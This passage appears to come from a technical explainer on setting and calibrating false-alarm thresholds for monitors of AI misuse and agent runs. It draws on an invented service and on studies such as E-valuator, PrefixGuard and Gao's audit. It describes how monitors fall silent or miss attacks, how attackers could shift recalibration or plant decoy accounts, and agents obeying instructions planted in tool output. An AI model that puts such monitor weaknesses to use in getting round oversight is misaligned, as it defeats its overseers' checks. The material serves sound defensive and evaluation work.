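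For accounts that stay open for years, a limit on false alarms per month or per million messages is better than a lifetime guarantee. Misuse can start at any time, for example when a criminal steals a password, and a lifetime guarantee makes late misuse hard to detect. Reviewers also work through alerts month by month, so a monthly rate is easier for them to plan around. A lifetime guarantee makes more sense for a single agent run, which is short and has little earlier activity that could mask misuse.

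A provider could compromise by restarting an e-process each month, with a 0.05% limit on the chance of a false alert that month. A benign account's chance of a false alert over ten years would then be at most 5.8%, but this method has the same weaknesses as a monthly count of flags. The CUSUM avoids fixed restart dates because an account starts afresh whenever its sum returns to zero.

### Alerts that arrive every day

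The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses the p-values of all accounts to set a threshold. A provider that opens alerts daily can't wait for all of them, and new accounts keep arriving. Statisticians call testing under these conditions *online* multiple testing. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) describes the setting as an infinite stream of hypotheses, one at each time step.

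Many online methods treat the false discovery rate as a budget. Each account gets its own significance level when it is tested, which uses part of the budget, and each alert adds to the budget. A common rule keeps the sum of all levels so far to at most $q$ times the number of alerts so far, where $q$ is the acceptable false discovery rate. Until the first alert, the rule counts one. If the invented service tests a million accounts a month, raises 100 alerts and sets $q$ to 20%, the levels can sum to 20, an average of 0.00002 per account. That average equals the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the hundredth account. With no alerts, it would be 100 times stricter. A long period without alerts can therefore leave too little budget to catch the next misuser.

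Accounts also change after their first test. If the service treated every daily check as a new hypothesis, a million accounts would require 30 million tests a month. *Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference* (2025) deals with streams in which both the hypotheses and the data for each one keep arriving. It turns an e-process into an *always-valid p-value*, which is 1 divided by the highest value the e-process has reached. Each account then needs only one significance level, however often the software checks it. At a level of 0.00002, the account triggers an alert when its e-process reaches 50,000.

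The daily order of decisions also matters, because most online methods decide on each account using only the evidence available when its turn comes. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (2024) relaxes this, so a borderline account from Monday can still become an alert on Friday if other alerts have enlarged the budget by then. *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) points out that guarantees on the false discovery rate usually hold only at times fixed in advance, not when a manager checks the share of false alerts because of a recent surge. The paper uses e-values to bound the number of correct alerts in any group the manager picks, at any time.

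### Calibrating on the highest value of each run

These methods need the probabilities $p$ and $q$, which a real provider has to estimate. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) built a sequential test that allows for errors in the estimates. They wanted to stop AI agents that were going to give a wrong answer, so their "benign" runs are the successful ones. Another model, the *verifier*, scores the agent's work after each step.

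E-valuator first learns what the scores mean. For each step number it trains a simple classifier to predict from the scores so far whether the run will succeed. Bayes' rule converts that prediction into an estimate of Wald's ratio. If $\hat g_t$ is the predicted chance of success after step $t$ and $\hat\pi$ is the share of runs that succeed, the estimated ratio is

$$\hat M_t = \frac{1-\hat g_t}{\hat g_t}\times\frac{\hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi}.$$

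Ville's threshold of $1/\alpha$ is safe only for exact ratios, so E-valuator sets its threshold from a separate calibration set. It takes the highest $\hat M_t$ in each successful run and places the threshold near the top of those maxima, with a margin for chance. A run crosses the threshold at some step exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold, so using the maxima accounts for the repeated checks. The method therefore works for runs of any length and for scores that depend on each other, provided future successful runs resemble the calibration runs.

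On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, Sadhuka and colleagues allowed false alarms on 40% of successful runs and got these results:

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verifier's score with a fixed threshold | 60% | 84% |
| Variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated on maxima | 12% | 36% |

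Only the last two methods kept to the limit, and E-valuator caught more than twice as many failing runs as the other. This comparison somewhat overstates E-valuator's advantage, because the other method used less than a third of what the limit allowed. The verifier in this test was a language model that wrote its probability as text, so its scores may have had too few distinct values for the method to use the full allowance. The variant of Ville's threshold exceeded the limit only slightly on HotpotQA, but it also exceeded it on three of the five other datasets.

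The first row shows why a provider can't infer a false-positive rate from a probability score. The paper gives an extreme example in which 99% of runs score 0.005 and the rest score 0.5, and both scores are accurate probabilities of success. Stopping every run that scores below 0.01 would stop half of all successful runs, even though each stopped run had only a 0.5% chance of success.

Sadhuka and colleagues suggest that their method could be used on harmful runs in the future, but they tested it only on mathematics and question answering, with false-alarm limits far looser than a misuse monitor could tolerate. To learn the ratio, a provider would also need many known misuse cases, which are much harder to collect than wrong answers. On one of the mathematics datasets, many of the stops came after the first step, so that test provides little information about how the method handles evidence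 that builds up slowly.

### Monitors that never raise an alert

Calibrating on maxima can also result in a monitor that raises no alarms. Huang, Hu and colleagues (*PrefixGuard*, 2026) trained monitors to warn that an agent was about to fail its task, allowing false alarms on at most 10% of successful runs. Their main monitor is a small neural network that updates its risk estimate after each step. They also trained *finite automata*, which are easier for people to inspect. An automaton moves between a limited number of states as the run proceeds, and each state has one fixed risk.

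In one comparison, 25 of the 48 automata trained directly from the agents' steps raised no alert on any test run, because they could produce only a few different scores. Successful runs reached the riskiest state so often that alerting there would have exceeded the budget. The calibration rule therefore set the threshold above that state's risk, which was the highest score a run could get.

The paper gives the numbers for automata built by another method, which raised no alarms on the same benchmark of web-browsing tasks. The calibration set had 136 successful runs, so at most 12 could exceed the threshold. But between 15 and 62 of them reached the riskiest state, depending on the automaton. This is the same problem as with whole-number flag counts, but the scale is even coarser.

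A provider could easily miss this if it checked only how well the monitor ranks runs. On the web tasks, the silent automata's average precision was still 90% to 97% of the neural network's. The network could use the budget because nearly every calibration run had a different maximum score. Its average recall on the four benchmarks ranged from 56% to 93%. On another benchmark, giving the automata between 80 and 167 states instead of about a dozen also helped, reducing the number of silent automata from 13 of 24 to one, while average precision barely changed.

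Ties can also cause the opposite error. Huang and colleagues found that an earlier version of their software had rounded away the tiny step that separates the threshold from the tied scores. Several automata raised alerts they shouldn't have, which made their recall and false-alarm rates look higher. A provider should check how many benign units share the top score before trusting a threshold near that score.

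Even without ties, the false-alarm rate in a given test can exceed the budget. On a set of customer-service tasks, the neural network's false-alarm rate was between 10.8% and 13.1%. The calibration and test sets each had 718 successful runs, so chance alone could plausibly produce an excess of that size.

### Flags at the wrong moment

When the software checks after every message, the timing of the first flag matters as well as whether there is one. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues measures this with a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's final goal. In the phishing example from the first section, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

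The table shows how four monitors, all using the same language model, perform on decomposition attacks. Recall and the middle timing column use the best threshold that flags at most 10% of benign runs, chosen separately for each. The last column uses a threshold set in advance on other benign runs.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | First flag in window | First flag in window, threshold set in advance |
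|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| All requests so far | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| The agent's latest action, with the full history | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| Suspicious quotations from the history | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 38% |

The monitor with the highest AUC and recall has the worst timing. AUC doesn't measure timing, because it uses only the highest score in each run, wherever it occurs. A monitor whose scores rise at message 1 can have the same AUC as one whose scores rise at message 25.

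Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, and many were less wrong than they appear in the table. The second monitor often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it. When Pramod and colleagues moved those flags to the agent's next message, the monitor's share in the window rose from 17% to 41%. They also examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was a plain mistake.

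An early flag is a problem if it stops the agent automatically, because it interrupts work that may still turn out to be harmless. But a reviewer who looks at the account an hour later would probably want a flag on the phishing draft. Late flags would be worse in both cases because stolen data can't be recalled, but no monitor flagged more than 3% of harmful runs late.

The same distinction applies when the agent refuses. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful runs but had the agent refuse at the first harmful step. With most language models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies, and the benchmark counts these flags as false positives. That is reasonable for scoring the agent's run, but an alert on the account would be correct because the user was still trying to carry out an attack.

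## Estimating the threshold from data

A real provider doesn't know the flag rates behind the invented service's thresholds, but it can place a threshold above nearly all the scores in a calibration set:

1. Draw units at random from recent traffic, at most one per customer, and leave out any that helped to train the classifier.
2. Compute each unit's aggregated score exactly as the live system would, over the same period and with the same aggregation rule. If the live system checks after every message, record the highest value the score reached.
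3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, choose a rank $r$, and alert on any new unit that scores strictly above the $r$th score.

A threshold set at the rank that leaves 5% of the sample above it will exceed a 5% false-positive rate about half the time, because the highest scores in a sample are about as likely to be too low as too high. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this method on 1,000 simulated datasets, and the true rate was above 5% in about half of them. They found that cross-validation did no better.

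A safer rank allows for this. Let $\alpha$ be the highest acceptable false-positive rate and $m$ the number of benign units in the sample. The $r$th highest score is too low a threshold only if fewer than $r$ of the $m$ units come from the top $\alpha$ of the benign population. If the units are independent, the chance of this is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{r-1}\binom{m}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{m-i}.$$

The provider takes the largest $r$ that keeps this sum at or below $\delta$, the risk it accepts of exceeding the limit. With 100 units, an $\alpha$ of 10% and a $\delta$ of 5%, the threshold is the fifth highest score, which leaves four units above it instead of ten. Tied scores make the threshold stricter but don't break the guarantee. Sadhuka and colleagues choose E-valuator's threshold this way.

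### How many benign units are enough

The strictest threshold the sample can supply is its highest score, at $r=1$. The sum is then $(1-\alpha)^m$, so the provider needs

$$m \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

| Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Units needed for 90% confidence | Units needed for 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.05% | 4,605 | 5,990 |

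(Tong and colleagues swap the 45 and the 29.) With fewer units, no score in the sample is high enough to support the claim, and E-valuator sets an infinite threshold, so it never raises an alert. In *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, Deng (2026) calculates that 150 normal images can't support any limit below 1.98%.

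*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) applies the same minimum to scores for moderation prompts and agent runs, and counts only the examples that the decision rule selects. Supporting a 5% limit with 90% confidence takes 45 selected examples, so a rule that selects a tenth of the data would need about 450 examples in total.

A sample of the minimum size gives a valid threshold but usually a needlessly strict one. On average, a share $r/(m+1)$ of benign units will score above the $r$th highest score, if there are no ties. For a limit of 0.05% at 95% confidence, this gives:

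| Benign accounts | Rank of the threshold | Average false-positive rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,990 | 1 | 0.017% |
| about 31,400 | 10 | 0.032% |
| about 124,300 | 50 | 0.040% |

A threshold set from the minimum sample uses only a third of the permitted false positives, and it depends heavily on which accounts are sampled. Suppose the invented service draws 5,990 benign accounts and counts the flags on each. The highest count has a 42% chance of being two, a 48% chance of being three, and a 10% chance of being four or more. The service could therefore end up alerting at three, four or five flags.

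Recall varies with the threshold. In one of Deng's tests, a detector's AUC varied by only about 0.006 across three splits of the data, while the share of defects it caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. Each split changed the detector's reference images as well as the calibration images, so the threshold may not account for the whole range.

A weaker guarantee needs less data. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* distinguishes between keeping the error rate within its limit on average over possible calibration sets and keeping it there with high probability for the provider's own set. Conformal p-values give the first guarantee. For a 0.05% limit they need only 1,999 accounts, but the true error rate will exceed the limit for about 37% of calibration sets. That may be acceptable to a provider that recalibrates every month, because the months above and below the limit roughly average out. A provider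 that keeps one threshold for a year has more reason to want the stronger guarantee.

### Why more messages from the same accounts do not help

The $m$ in these formulas counts independent units. Three hundred heavy accounts in the invented service send 1.5 million messages a month but supply only 300 account scores, which is enough for a limit of about 1%. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) describes the same problem in medical databases that hold several observations of each patient. Observations from one patient resemble each other, so methods that treat all observations as interchangeable lose their guarantee.

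The penetration testers from the earlier example make up 0.1% of the benign accounts. A random sample of 300 benign accounts has a 74% chance of containing none of them. Reading ten times as many messages from the same 300 accounts wouldn't change that. A sample of 5,990 accounts would contain about six of them.

To set a threshold for single agent runs, the provider can draw one run at random from each account. The 2018 paper calls this single subsampling, and recommends repeating the draw and combining the results when a guarantee matters. This gives every customer equal weight, so the resulting false-positive rate describes a typical customer's run. The rate across real traffic may be higher, because heavy users start more of the runs and may have a higher false-positive rate.

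*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) uses repeated observations within each group to obtain a stronger kind of guarantee, but leaves open how best to balance the number of groups against the number of measurements in each. The choice is simpler for a threshold on whole accounts, because each account has only one score for the period.

### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao tested in 2026 whether monitors with good AUCs also give usable alerts. The monitors used probes, text features or both. Each had a threshold for a 5% and a 10% false-positive limit, set by the ranking method above with 95% confidence, and Gao then applied the thresholds to new data. The four settings differ in what the monitor predicts:

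- Models Under Pressure: whether a message describes a high-stakes situation
- LASR: whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, judged before it writes anything
- AgentDojo: whether an agent will carry out an instruction that an attacker has planted in a tool's output
- ST-WebAgentBench: whether an agent working in customer-management software will fail its task

The table gives the results for monitors that combine the probe with text features.

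| Setting | Benign calibration units | AUC | False positives and recall at the 5% limit | False positives and recall at the 10% limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.96 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.93 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.80 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao had required recall of at least 80% at both limits, and no monitor in the table achieved it. But in the first two settings, adding the probe to the text features improved recall at the 5% limit by 26 and 11 percentage points.

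Gao analyses the failures by asking whether the data can support a threshold, whether a valid threshold detects any misuse, and whether it still holds on new data. Collecting more benign units helps with the first problem but may not help with the other two.

ST-WebAgentBench has too few benign task templates to set a threshold with a 10% limit on false positives. That limit needs at least 29 templates, and the benchmark's 23 can support a limit no stricter than about 12%. The monitor therefore raised no alerts, and a reader who saw only its false-positive rate of zero could mistake this for an excellent result.

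LASR had plenty of calibration units, but too many harmless requests scored as high as the ones the model would refuse. Gao tried training a monitor for low false-positive rates. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81% with fewer false positives. This was an exploratory test on results Gao had already seen, and a similar attempt at the 5% limit lowered recall from 72% to 57%. Even so, the 10% result is a clear example of a monitor with a lower AUC being the better choice at a particular threshold.

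AgentDojo has the largest gap between AUC and detection. A secondary monitor, which averaged the model's activations over the whole request, reached an AUC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt at the 5% limit. Part of the gap arises because the AUC compares single attempts, while detection was measured on whole cases. Gao ran each case ten times and set the threshold from the highest score among a case's safe attempts. More attempts raise that maximum and therefore the threshold. When Gao recalibrated the text-based monitor for a single attempt per case, it caught 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% limit, compared with 2 of 38 when it was calibrated for ten attempts.

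The AgentDojo thresholds also did not hold on new data. At the 10% limit, the three main monitors raised false alarms on 14 or 15 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7% to 20.0%). For the probe, Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a result this bad less than 0.2% of the time, even allowing for luck in the calibration sample. The calibration and test cases must have differed systematically, perhaps partly because they involved different user tasks.

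The false-positive rate also varied by type of task. At the 5% limit, both of the text-based monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the chat program Slack, where its false-positive rate was 14%, compared with 2.7% overall.

The AgentDojo test had two fewer harmful cases than the minimum Gao set in advance, and none of the four settings involves customer accounts. The audit gives examples of how a threshold can fail, but Gao doesn't offer it as an estimate of how often thresholds fail.

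### Calibrating on windows or on whole histories

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) compares calibration on short pieces of machine histories with calibration on complete histories. In the study, a monitor checks an AI agent that schedules repairs using predictions of how long each machine will last. If a prediction conflicts with recent predictions for the same machine, the monitor passes the decision to a person. The aim was to do this for at most 5% of the sensor readings from machines that nobody had tampered with.

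They first set the thresholds from individual windows of 30 operating cycles. They then ran the monitor over the whole histories of other engines, exactly as it would run in use, and loosened the thresholds until the average share of escalated windows was within the limit. The results are for 100 simulated jet engines:

| Monitor | Windows escalated, calibrated per window | Windows escalated, calibrated per history |
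|---|---:|---:|
| Compares with the last 5 accepted predictions | 14.0% | 3.4% |
| Compares with the last 10 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| Compares with the last 30 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Per-window calibration fails here partly because one rejection can cause more. The monitor leaves a rejected prediction out of the engine's history, so it compares the next prediction with older ones and may reject that too. Neighbouring windows also share 29 of their 30 cycles, so thousands of them contain far less independent evidence than the same number of separate windows would. In an account monitor that resets or updates a baseline after each alert, one alert could likewise cause more.

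The table somewhat overstates the importance of the unit, because the per-window thresholds came from ten engines and the second method had another 50 available. The monitor with the longest memory also met the target without any correction.

The guarantee applies to the average engine. With per-window calibration and a memory of five predictions, a tenth of the engines had at least a third of their windows escalated. Whole-history calibration reduced that share of windows to about 8%, still above the 5% target. The share of a history that the monitor escalates also differs from the false-positive rate of an account alert, which depends on whether the monitor escalates anything at all.

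### Misusers in the calibration set

Even a small calibration set can contain undetected misusers. At the invented service's base rate, a random sample of 5,990 accounts has a 45% chance of including at least one misuser. The threshold for a sample of that size is its highest score, so a single misuser with 25 flags would raise the threshold to 25, and the service would miss slightly more than half of its other misusers.

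*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) measured this effect on six image datasets with a 1% false-positive limit. It also tested two remedies. The first deletes the highest scores without checking them, and the second has someone label the 50 highest and deletes only the confirmed outliers.

| Outliers in the calibration set | False positives, no cleaning | Highest scores deleted unchecked | 50 highest labelled |
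|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

Without cleaning, the detector stayed within its limit but lost recall. With 3% contamination, labelling 50 items raised recall by about half, nearly as much as removing every outlier would have. Deleting the top scores without checking them also removes innocent items, which lowers the threshold too far. Setting the threshold from a fresh set of 50 randomly chosen, labelled items was useless because a sample that small can't support a 1% limit.

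In the invented service, only about 50 of 5,990 benign accounts have any flags, so reviewers could check every one that might affect the threshold. They should judge the content and ignore the score. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) proves that a provider underestimates its false-positive rate if it uses the model's own score to decide which unlabelled cases are fraud. Among label-cleaning methods that make the same number of errors, using the model's own score gives the lowest estimate.

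### Labels that exist only for reviewed accounts

Most accounts have no label, because reviewers open only those that raised an alert. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) uses the term *selective labels* for cases where an earlier decision determines who gets a label. Medical researchers have long studied a related problem, *verification bias*, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test.

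Selective labels can make a threshold too low or too high. If the invented service used the any-flag rule and then calibrated only on accounts that had never raised an alert, none of those accounts would have a flag, so the rule's estimated false-positive rate would be zero, although the real one is 0.84%. If the service used the three-flag rule and calibrated on the accounts that reviewers had cleared, every one of those accounts would have at least three flags, and the new threshold would be far too high.

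The remedy is to draw the calibration accounts at random, whether or not they raised an alert. Harmless accounts that raised an alert have to stay in the sample, since they are the false positives the provider is trying to measure. The random audits described earlier can supply such a sample.

Automatic suspension makes the problem worse. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that a bank never learns the true label of a case its system has classified as fraud, though it eventually learns of the frauds the system missed. An AI provider may not learn of its missed cases either. It should therefore keep sending a random share of automatically suspended accounts to a reviewer. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) is about how much audit evidence a fraud team needs, and how recent it must be, before the team automates each type of action.

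### New models and products

A threshold can go out of date even if the provider never changes the classifier. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open-weight language models, updated the models in twelve ways and retested the unchanged probes. Compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely rarely mattered. After fine-tuning (further training on new examples), AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases.

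AUC understates the practical damage. For the probe that detects harmful requests, the median loss across updates was 0.024 in AUC but 10 percentage points in recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Recall was presumably measured with a new threshold for each updated model. A provider that kept its old threshold could also exceed its false-positive limit.

Duan repaired the probes without new labels by running the old and new models on the same prompts and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. This fixed all 111 cases that needed repair, but by a lenient standard that counted a repair if it recovered half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70. The provider would still need to recalibrate the threshold afterwards.

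Scores from classifiers that read text can also change, even though these classifiers don't depend on a model's internal activations. A new model may explain security topics in more detail, and a new agent product may multiply the number of messages per account.

One remedy is *shadow running*, in which the new system scores live traffic but can't raise alerts until the provider has set its threshold. A monthly score needs a month of shadow running. If the provider has kept past conversations, it can save time by rescoring them with a new classifier. Rescoring doesn't work for a new language model, because the past conversations contain the old model's answers and the users' reactions to them. The provider could instead release the new model to a random group of customers first and set the threshold from their scores.

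After launch, the false-positive rate is fairly easy to track. Nearly all accounts are benign, so the rate is almost exactly the number of alerts that reviewers clear divided by the number of active accounts. A 0.05% limit allows the invented service about 500 cleared alerts a month. If reviewers cleared 900, the provider should recalibrate on recent traffic. The provider can't measure recall this way, because misusers who never triggered an alert don't appear among the reviewed alerts.

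Attackers can also manipulate recalibration. In *ConfGuard*, an attacker who altered the readings gradually could shift the history that the monitor used for comparison, and caused harmful false alarms on 64% of healthy windows. A monitor that compares an account with its own past is vulnerable in the same way. A threshold estimated from thousands of accounts is harder to move, unless it is set at the highest score, which one planted account could raise.

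### Short histories and long-lived accounts

A threshold calibrated on short histories can be much too low for long ones. Suppose the invented service counts flags over a month but calibrates on accounts it has watched for only a week. In a week, a benign heavy account has a 0.024% chance of getting three false flags, so a three-flag threshold appears to meet the 0.05% limit. Over the full month the chance is 1.4%, about 60 times as high.

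Arunkumar and colleagues found a smaller effect in their simulations. With thresholds set per window, the monitor escalated 4.6% of windows on average when the test histories stopped at a random point, and 9.8% when they continued until the machine failed. Calibrating on whole histories reduced the second figure to 3.3%, but it also made harmful tampering easier to hide. The size of the effect may not carry over to accounts, because machines become harder to judge as they wear out and accounts have no direct equivalent of this.

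The provider should score accounts only over periods of the same length as those in its calibration set. Older accounts, even when available, may be unrepresentative because the provider has already suspended some of the benign accounts with high scores.

The provider should also calibrate light, regular and heavy accounts separately, so that the promised rate also holds for heavy accounts. For a 0.05% limit, this takes 5,990 accounts per group, or 8,187 if the provider wants 95% confidence that all three thresholds are within the limit. The invented service has 10,000 heavy accounts, which is barely enough. A provider with only 300 large business customers can't support a limit stricter than about 1% for them, however long it collects their messages. It has to accept a looser limit, rely on a statistical model of how flags cluster, or score those customers' individual users.

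## Review capacity and the consequences of an alert

A provider with enough benign accounts for calibration can find a threshold that meets whatever false-positive limit it chooses. The number of alerts its reviewers can examine caps that limit.

Suppose the invented service employs ten reviewers. Each has 120 hours a month for examining accounts, and a proper examination takes 30 minutes, so the team's review capacity is 2,400 accounts a month. Let $K$ be the capacity, $N$ the number of benign accounts, $M$ the number of misusing ones and $r$ the recall. The reviewers can keep up only if the false-positive rate $f$ satisfies

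$$f \le \frac{K - rM}{N}.$$

If all 100 misusers trigger alerts, a review queue of 2,400 has room for 2,300 false positives, or 0.23% of a million benign accounts. With only 100 misusers to find, the precision of a full queue is at most 100 in 2,400, or about 4%.

| Alert rule in the invented service | Alerts a month | Share of capacity |
|---|---:|---:|
| One flag | 8,493 | 354% |
| Two flags | 1,043 | 43% |
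| Three flags | 244 | 10% |
| Three flags, clustered on 1,000 accounts | 730 | 30% |

A provider has no reason to aim for the ceiling. The 0.05% limit used in earlier examples would fill at most a quarter of the reviewers' time, and they could spend the rest on random audits and appeals. Spare capacity also leaves room for growth in traffic. If every benign customer sent twice as many messages, the two-flag rule would produce about 2,900 alerts a month instead of 1,043, which is more than the team could review.

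### One false alert per customer per day

Some security companies set thresholds from a budget of this kind. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (Drew, Zinar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built at CrowdStrike for suspicious searches of a company's internal directory. By default every user can read the whole directory, so an intruder with one stolen password can use it to map the network. The detector's loosest threshold catches as much as possible while customers get fewer than one false positive a day on average, and a stricter threshold lowers that limit to 0.5. The limits were meant to prevent alert fatigue, in which frequent false alerts erode customers' confidence in a detector.

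The detector caught up to 65% of malicious searches in held-out data. That figure is approximate because nobody labelled the searches by hand. A search counted as malicious if it was unusual and the same user had triggered a trusted alert from another security product around the same time.

The data contained about 6 billion searches from 367 customers over 90 days, or about 180,000 per customer per day. A budget of one false positive per customer per day would therefore let a classifier wrongly flag only about 1 in 180,000 searches, which is a very demanding standard. But a simple filter first removed the searches that were common at each customer, leaving about 39 per customer per day. A classifier that scores only those can wrongly flag about 1 in 40 and still meet the budget. However, the filter also hides any attacker who uses only common searches.

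A false-alert budget per customer makes sense for CrowdStrike because its customers have their own analysts, so review capacity grows with the number of customers. An AI provider usually has one central team. One false alert per account per day would give the invented service 30 million false alerts a month, but its ten reviewers can handle only about one per benign account every 36 years.

### Fixed thresholds and ranked lists

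With a fixed threshold, the standard of suspicion stays the same and the workload varies. If a team instead reviews the 2,400 highest-ranked accounts each month, its workload is constant, but the minimum score that leads to a review changes from month to month.

Take the earlier example in which the 100 misusers of the invented service each send only four harmful messages from light accounts:

| How the invented service chooses accounts | Accounts examined | Misusers among them |
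|---|---:|---:|
| At least two flags | 1,012 | 69 |
| The 2,400 with the most flags, ties broken at random | 2,400 | 73 |
| The 2,400 with the smallest p-values for their size | 2,400 | 94 |

Filling the queue with the accounts that have the most flags more than doubles the work but finds only four more misusers. Most of the extra reviews go to accounts with a single flag, and there are far too many of those to review them all. Ranking by p-value puts single-flag light accounts ahead of single-flag regular accounts, so the reviewers get through all of the light ones. This ranking would do worse if the misuse came from heavy accounts.

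Unlike a fixed threshold, a ranked list makes a misuser's chance of being reviewed depend on what everyone else did that month. If a viral prompt causes thousands of false flags, they can push a real misuser off the list. An attacker could do the same with decoy accounts. Under a fixed threshold, the surge creates a backlog, which managers can at least see.

The two methods work well together. The provider can set a minimum score, rank the accounts above it and count how many the reviewers didn't reach. If that number keeps growing, the provider needs a better detector, more reviewers or a higher threshold.

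### Why queues lengthen near full use

A team can fall behind even when it has enough hours on paper, because alerts arrive irregularly and some accounts take longer to examine than others. For one reviewer, if alerts arrive at random and review times vary randomly around an average of $S$, the average wait before a review starts is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,S,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the reviewer's time that alerts take up. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. An idle hour on a quiet day is lost for good, so a team with little slack can't make up for the busy days. The corresponding formula for ten reviewers gives much shorter waits, because whoever is free can take the next alert:

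| Share of capacity used | Average wait, ten reviewers with a shared queue | Average wait, one specialist with a separate queue |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 6 minutes | 2 hours |
| 95% | 50 minutes | 9.5 hours |
| 99% | 4.8 hours | 49.5 hours |

These are working hours, so 49.5 hours is more than a week. The right-hand column is a concern for rare and serious harms, because if only one person on the team is qualified to judge alerts about biological weapons, those alerts could wait longest.

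The formula also assumes that alerts arrive independently, so real surges are worse than it predicts. Suppose a viral prompt causes 2,000 extra false alerts in a day at the invented service. Under the two-flag rule, the team has room for 1,357 more reviews a month and would clear the backlog in about six weeks. A team that was already 95% busy would need more than 16 months to clear it.

Reviewers under pressure may instead spend less time on each account. The share of misusers the provider stops is the detector's recall multiplied by the share of alerted misusers that reviewers recognise. In the four-message example, lowering the threshold from two flags to one raises the detector's recall from 69% to 94%, but leaves reviewers about eight minutes per account. If reviewers recognise 95% of misusers in half an hour and 70% in eight minutes, the provider stops about 66% of misusers either way.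 Those recognition rates are guesses, but a provider can measure its own by putting known cases of misuse into the queue without telling the reviewers.

### Automated second review

A language model can read an account's history far faster than a person, so many providers use one to screen alerts before staff see them. Suppose an AI reviewer dismisses 90% of the invented service's false alerts and passes on 95% of the real ones. Under the any-flag rule, staff would then get 934 alerts a month instead of 8,493, which is well within their capacity. Precision would rise from 1.2% to about 10%, and the service would miss five of its 100 misusers.

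It's tempting to add a second AI reviewer and expect the same gain again. If $f_1$ is the first stage's false-positive rate, the rate after both stages is

$$f = f_1 \times f_{2\mid 1},$$

where $f_{2\mid 1}$ is the share of the first stage's false positives that the second stage also gets wrong. That share can be much larger than the second stage's error rate on ordinary accounts. A penetration tester's messages look like an attack to almost any reader who doesn't know about the client's permission. The table compares reviewers that make independent errors with reviewers that all fail on the same 500 accounts:

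| AI reviews in the invented service | False alerts left, independent errors | False alerts left, 500 accounts that no AI review clears |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 8,393 | 8,393 |
| 1 | 839 | 1,289 |
| 2 | 84 | 579 |
| 3 | 8 | 508 |

The first review is worth having in both columns, but the third achieves almost nothing when the reviews share errors. Meta's results, described earlier, fit the right-hand column because most of both systems' errors involved businesses that had changed their advertising. A second stage helps more if it uses different evidence, such as a customer's verified profession or records from another security product.

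The first stage also limits recall, because the second stage never examines what the first doesn't escalate. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) studied this with web attacks in *Escalate or Close*. In their set-up, a fast model reads every request to a website, closes most of them as harmless, and escalates the rest to a slower reviewer, which can be a large language model or a person. They limited the share of harmless requests the fast model may escalate, which they call its "benign budget", and tested it on kinds of attack they had left out when training it and setting its thresholds.

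One of the fast models was ModernBERT, a small language model trained on the other kinds of attack. With a 5% budget, it escalated 50% to 81% of path traversal attacks (attempts to reach files that a website isn't meant to share), depending on the training run. It gave 37% to 60% of these unfamiliar attacks less than a 5% chance of being malicious. When its training included path traversal attacks, it escalated nearly all of them.

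Two commercial models, Jev and Clef, did much better without any training on the task:

| Benign budget | Unfamiliar attacks escalated by Jev | Unfamiliar attacks escalated by Clef | Benign escalations per million benign requests |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | at least 97.6% | at least 97.6% | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 82–97% | 68–91% | 1,000 |

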